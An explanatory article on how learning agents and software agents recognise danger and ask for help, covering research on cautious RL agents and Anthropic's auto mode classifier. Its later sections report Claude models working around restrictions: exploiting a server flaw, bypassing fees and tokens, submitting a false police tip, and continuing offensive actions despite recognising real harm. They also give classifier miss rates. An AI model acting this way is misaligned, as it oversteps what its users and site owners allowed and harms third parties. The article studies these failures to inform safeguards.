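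In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has 11 actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always gives 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but the agent isn't told that. After training the agent, they showed it pictures of clothing and letters. The table shows how often it chose the eleventh action.

| Pictures | One network, no caution | 1-of-20, separate policy for each picture | 1-of-20, one policy for all pictures |
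|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | Almost never | 2% | Almost never |
| Clothing | Under 2% | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% | 6% |

The agent became cautious because every network had learned that the eleventh action, asking for help, gives the same reward whatever the picture shows, while their predictions for the other ten actions differed. The letters for which it didn't ask for help tended to look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. The agent was much less cautious when it used one policy for all pictures. A network that predicts a bad result for one picture may predict a good one for another, so the worst case over thousands of pictures is milder.

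Other tasks made the safe action harder to find. In one, naming a higher digit earned a larger reward when it was right and a larger penalty when it was wrong, so a low digit was the cautious choice for a strange picture. The more cautious agents generally chose lower digits. The researchers then added a help action that was useful only when a signal in the input showed that help was available. The cautious agents often used it for pictures of clothing when the signal was on and never when it was off.

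The last task was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and hitting one at a higher speed brought a larger penalty. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Agents that planned for the average case almost always drove at full speed, because fast driving on the road had always earned a high reward. The more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of their networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

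In the driving game, the agent did have a record of harm, but only of small harms in a different place. Without any collisions in training, the networks would have had no basis for predicting that hitting an obstacle was bad.

The method also needs a suitable amount of data. With only 1% of the digits and some noise in the rewards, the networks hadn't learned that the help action was reliable, and planning for the worst case didn't make the agent cautious. With 10% of the digits, the link between worst-case planning and asking for help was stronger than with the full set. One possible reason is that networks tend to agree more as their training data grows, as Li and colleagues noted.

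Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes how the road looks and how well the tyres grip. Their method covers uncertainty about reward, but it assumes the agent can already predict how its actions affect the world. A car using it might treat a white road as possibly unsafe but would still plan as if its brakes worked normally.

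### Asking when nothing similar is on record

An agent with a mentor can avoid much of this guesswork, but it needs to know when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a rule for when to ask and proves how well it works.

One approach is to score each step by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and multiply these chances together. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The total risk across all steps therefore has to stay low, not just the average risk per step.

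Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

difference in safety between the mentor's action for this situation and its action for another ≤ *L* × distance between the two situations

Both actions are judged in the present situation, and *L* is a fixed number. The agent then follows a simple procedure:

1. It keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's past answers.
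2. It uses these weights to choose a proposed action.
3. It looks for the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and records the answer.

It also asks at random from time to time to keep improving the weights.

The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm when it does. Suppose *L* is 0.02 and the agent accepts distances of up to 0.5. Each wrong action then adds at most 1 percentage point of risk, so five wrong actions add at most about 5 points. For longer runs, the agent uses a stricter distance limit, which falls faster than the number of mistakes grows. As runs get longer, the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach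 zero.

This holds only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also prove that without this condition, an agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right action, so that the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections.

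The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some mistakes can't be undone. A ruinous mistake on the first step counts against the agent even if it does its best afterwards, because the agent is compared with a mentor who started from the same place and may have avoided that mistake.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is how slowly the requests become rare when situations have many features. For *T* steps and *n* features, the limit on requests grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out the constants, which could make the figures larger, this is what it comes to over a million steps:

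| Features | Growth term for requests |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 530,000 |
| 100 | about 930,000 |

A camera picture has far more than 100 features, so the agent could ask at almost every step and still meet the guarantee. The researchers expect a set of earlier examples to help.

The agent also needs to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. The distance also has to match the danger. In their example, a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but nobody can calculate how much risk a given distance limit allows without knowing *L*.

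Human help can also arrive late, as in the San Francisco blackout, or not at all. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent without a mentor. The agent either carries out its task or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while carrying out the task gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be.

The agent knows that the task goes well on familiar inputs and that the reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance, so at distance *d* from familiar inputs it can lose at most *L* × *d*. It tries the task on moderately unfamiliar inputs, stops trying in any region where the results are clearly bad, and always abstains beyond a set distance. As the run gets longer, the average gap between its reward and that of the best possible choices approaches zero.

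Liaw and Plaut also prove that this caution is necessary. If extreme inputs are common enough, an agent that tries the task on its first input without checking how far that input is from familiar ones can have an infinite expected loss. And if every input is very far from familiar ones, no method can learn safely, so the agent should always abstain.

The set distance grows with the length of the run, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to recover a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, any mistake stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. That may be reasonable when the mistake spoils goods, but not when it kills someone. The agent also has to know *L* in advance and be able to abstain safely, which a moving car often can't do.

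### What separates harmless novelty from dangerous novelty

If an agent has never encountered a plastic bag or a mattress and both lie on the road ahead, each method needs some outside information to treat the two differently.

| Method | Outside information | When it would accept the bag but not the mattress |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The designer's reward, the training environment and a list of possible rewards | The possible rewards agree that bags don't matter but disagree about mattresses |
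| Pessimistic agent | Initial probabilities for world-models, and a mentor | The mentor has driven over a bag, or every model it considers treats bags as safe |
| Learned caution | A reliable safe action and small harms in the training data | The networks agree about bags but disagree about mattresses |
| Asking for help | A mentor and a measure of distance | The bag is close to something the mentor drove over, and the mattress isn't |
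| Exploring without a mentor | A safe way to abstain, a measure of distance and a known *L* | The bag is close enough to the familiar to try, and the mattress isn't |

If the outside information doesn't distinguish the mattress from the bag, the agent will avoid both, ask about both or drive over both. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses another kind of outside information, a conservative policy that engineers already trust. The agent switches to this policy when its own model becomes too uncertain. Switching can keep the agent safe near the mattress, but it doesn't by itself show that the bag is harmless.

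A mentor is probably the most useful source, because one answer can settle whether a situation is dangerous, which caution alone can't do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect questions to the designer to be important for this reason, and a single question would settle the pot of gold case. However, Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise that an agent's plan leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose such a plan. In their method and in those of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of approving the agent's choice.

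An agent without a mentor relies heavily on its measure of the distance between situations. A measure based on appearance might place a white plastic bag close to a white concrete block. A useful one would place the block near a mattress and far from the bag, because hitting the block or the mattress could cause a crash. To build that measure, engineers need to know what happens when a car hits each kind of object. They could learn this from physics, crash tests or other people's accidents, but not from the agent's own harmless experience.

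## When a software agent should stop and ask

A language model can run as an *agent*, a program that carries out a task on a computer by editing files, running commands, filling in forms and logging in to accounts. Like a self-driving car, an agent keeps encountering unfamiliar things, most of them harmless. It can usually ask the user who gave it the task. But the theoretical guarantees for asking a mentor depend on a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, which is hard to define for commands and accounts.

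### How software differs from a road

A self-driving car has much the same task on every trip. An agent's task is whatever the user typed, and the user often leaves out something important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models, and Claude Code is its agent for programmers.)

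An agent also gets few physical cues. A mattress on the road looks solid, but a live customer database and a practice copy may differ only in their names.

Whether a command does harm depends on who owns what it affects and who has permission. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name. The command would have been harmful if that job belonged to a colleague rather than the user. Sending code to a public website is likewise a leak, even if sending it to the team's private store is routine.

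Actions also range from trivial to irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10.

Stopping is usually much safer for a software agent than for a car. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash, but an agent that pauses to ask normally just takes up some of the user's time and attention. There are exceptions, such as when an agent stops halfway through moving a database.

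### The October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported that summer.

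The table describes typical obstacles and is based partly on Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a summary on a Korean forum for programmers. The last column gives a reason the model should have stopped.

| Obstacle | What the model did | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific tool on a university's server returned an error | Used a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation | The university had not offered its server for this |
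| A practice form didn't open | Used a real form instead | A real organisation would receive it |
| Data required a fee or an access token | Got around the restriction | The owner had limited access on purpose |
| A tool for fetching web pages limited the length of addresses | Used an outside service to shorten them | The limit applied to the tool, and the service belonged to someone else |

These obstacles, such as error messages and fees, are common online, so they would probably have received a low novelty score. The models needed to work out who had set each restriction and who would be affected if they got around it. The problem occurred with both Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the much more capable Claude Mythos 5.

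The best-documented case happened on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a real case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost 12 weeks later.

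The false tip did little harm, but the model's decision was still bad. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time on it or contacted the victim's family. An engineer who labelled the case "harmless" because of how it ended would make the same mistake as one who ignores a mattress because a car missed it by ten centimetres.

### How often the models went too far

Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The reported cases don't show how often a blocked model stops. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, so even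 rare behaviour will turn up eventually.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in ordinary office work is probably much lower, because this task called for hacking from the start.

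A model can also recognise a possible danger and carry on. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its earlier cybersecurity incidents, in which models had treated real systems as part of an exercise. In some of these incidents, models tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Better information about consequences would therefore help only if the model responded to it.

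Training may be part of the reason agents use workarounds instead of stopping to ask. Models learn many of their skills by trial and error, with a reward for completing tasks. If a workaround earns the reward, a model can learn to use workarounds elsewhere. Anthropic tries to filter out such cases during training, but can miss some.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, the tools blocked every case in the report. This test is necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Waymo's fixes for closed lanes and school buses also addressed known cases, and its cars then failed on new ones.

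Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is sensible in a test, where ending the task loses almost nothing, but it would be too drastic for most ordinary work.

Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so agents also have to handle unclear instructions safely.

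### People approve almost everything

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before every action that could change something. Claude Code did this by default. Users approved 93% of the requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 article.

If only 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

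Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, which replaces most of the requests with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

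These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' 13.6% rate, they would still miss most of them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing severe harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

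Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that they read a plan more carefully than one command in a long series, though many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since a user may prefer a different design.

### How well a classifier chooses

Auto mode decides which actions can go ahead in four steps:

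1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

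The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. As a result, it sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to delete.

Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its staff's agents and on invented attempts to leak data. In an "overeager" action, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

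| | Quick answer only | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes most of the needless blocks but misses more dangerous actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is overeager, about 1 block in 92 would be justified with the quick answer alone, compared with about 1 in 6 with both stages. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

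In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed change to a program), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode misses far more risky actions in harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions in a test with 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had authorised. Many of those actions were file edits, which bypass the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% doesn't apply to ordinary use, but ambiguous situations are the ones in which an agent most needs to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions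 when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the surrounding systems.

### Four questions to ask before acting

An agent can rank its possible actions with the same expected-loss rule as a car. The size of the harm depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action and how many people it affects. The chance of harm depends on whether the agent has permission and whether it has its facts right. Here is one simple way to score these:

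| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy to undo | Possible to undo with work | Can't reliably be undone |
| Reach | Only the agent's workspace | The user's other files or accounts | Other people |
| Authority | The user asked for this action, and it is theirs to approve | It fits the task, but nobody mentioned it | It goes beyond what the user or owner allowed |
| Doubt about the facts | The agent has checked | Probably right | A guess |

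score = (reversibility + reach) × (authority + doubt)

With a score of 0 to 3, the agent goes ahead. With 4 to 7, it first checks the facts or looks for a version of the action that is easier to undo. With 8 or more, it asks. The agent doesn't work around a restriction that someone has deliberately set, whatever the score. This rule would have covered the fee, the access token and the limit on web addresses in Anthropic's report.

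The exact numbers are a starting point that engineers would need to adjust using real cases. Even so, the numbers can show why an odd file name and an unexpected live account call for different responses.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the sales figures in a folder and then tidy it up. One file is named "xX_final_FINAL(7)~.csv", and the agent can't tell what it is for. Reading the file changes nothing, so the agent can read it and mention it in the summary. It should treat any instructions inside the file as text to report, because an attacker could have planted them. Deleting the file is riskier, because there may be no other copy and the user never mentioned it. The agent can move it to an archive folder instead.

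Suppose a user asks an agent to check that a refund button works, using a test account. The agent opens the page and finds what look like real customers and recent payments. The account is probably live. Until the agent knows whether it is, it should assess the risk of a refund as if the account were live.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Authority | Doubt | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
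| Read the oddly named file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Delete it | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Move it to an archive folder |
| Send a refund from the account | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | Ask |
| Send it after confirming that the account is live | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | Ask |
| Send it after the user approves this refund from the live account | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Go ahead |

The agent should stop and ask about the account, even though the file name is more unusual. More checking can't replace asking, because even if the agent is certain that the account is live, it still lacks permission to use it. But if it confirms that the account is a realistic practice copy, the refund is easy to undo and affects nobody, so the score falls to 0.

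The ranking depends on the agent noticing the signs. If it mistakes the live account for a test account and finds no reason to check, every score will be low, just as a car's danger score will be low if its cameras don't detect the mattress. A separate check on the action can catch some of these mistakes, especially if it has a record of which accounts are live. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role didn't match the request.

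For the most severe actions, a fixed rule may be safer than a score. Auto mode never approves sending private code or passwords to outside parties, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also prohibits its browser agent from trading stocks, and advises people to use a separate browser profile that isn't connected to their bank, healthcare or government accounts, so that the agent doesn't have to judge whether to use them.

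### Does asking make agents useless?

The main objection to asking is that it defeats the purpose of an agent. An agent that asks a question at 11 p.m. may do nothing until morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Another objection is that frequent questions make people less careful, as frequent alarms do in hospitals. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% supports this. Some users stop reading the requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

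This is a strong argument against asking about every command, but a much weaker one against asking about a few important ones. In the two cases above, the agent reads the oddly named file, moves it to an archive folder and asks only one question, about the refund. It can also state the important fact plainly in the question, since a person can judge "This account is live. Should I refund a real customer?" much more easily than a line of code.

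An agent can often avoid asking a question by finding a safer action, which auto mode encourages after a block. But looking for another action is uncomfortably close to the persistence in the October report. In another incident inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Saving the report in the project folder would have been a reasonable alternative, because it wouldn't have given anyone else access. Anthropic therefore instructs agents to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block.

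Choosing which questions to ask is harder. Auto mode reduces interruptions safely only if it identifies the actions that need approval, and it does worst when the user's permission is unclear. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who carefully reads every request.

Asking earlier could help, since users seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands. Before starting, an agent could list the accounts it expects to use, the people its work could affect and any steps it can't undo. The user would then settle most questions of permission in one review, and the agent would need to ask again only if it had to go beyond the plan. The agent checking the refund button would have listed the test account, so finding a live account would be a clear reason to stop.
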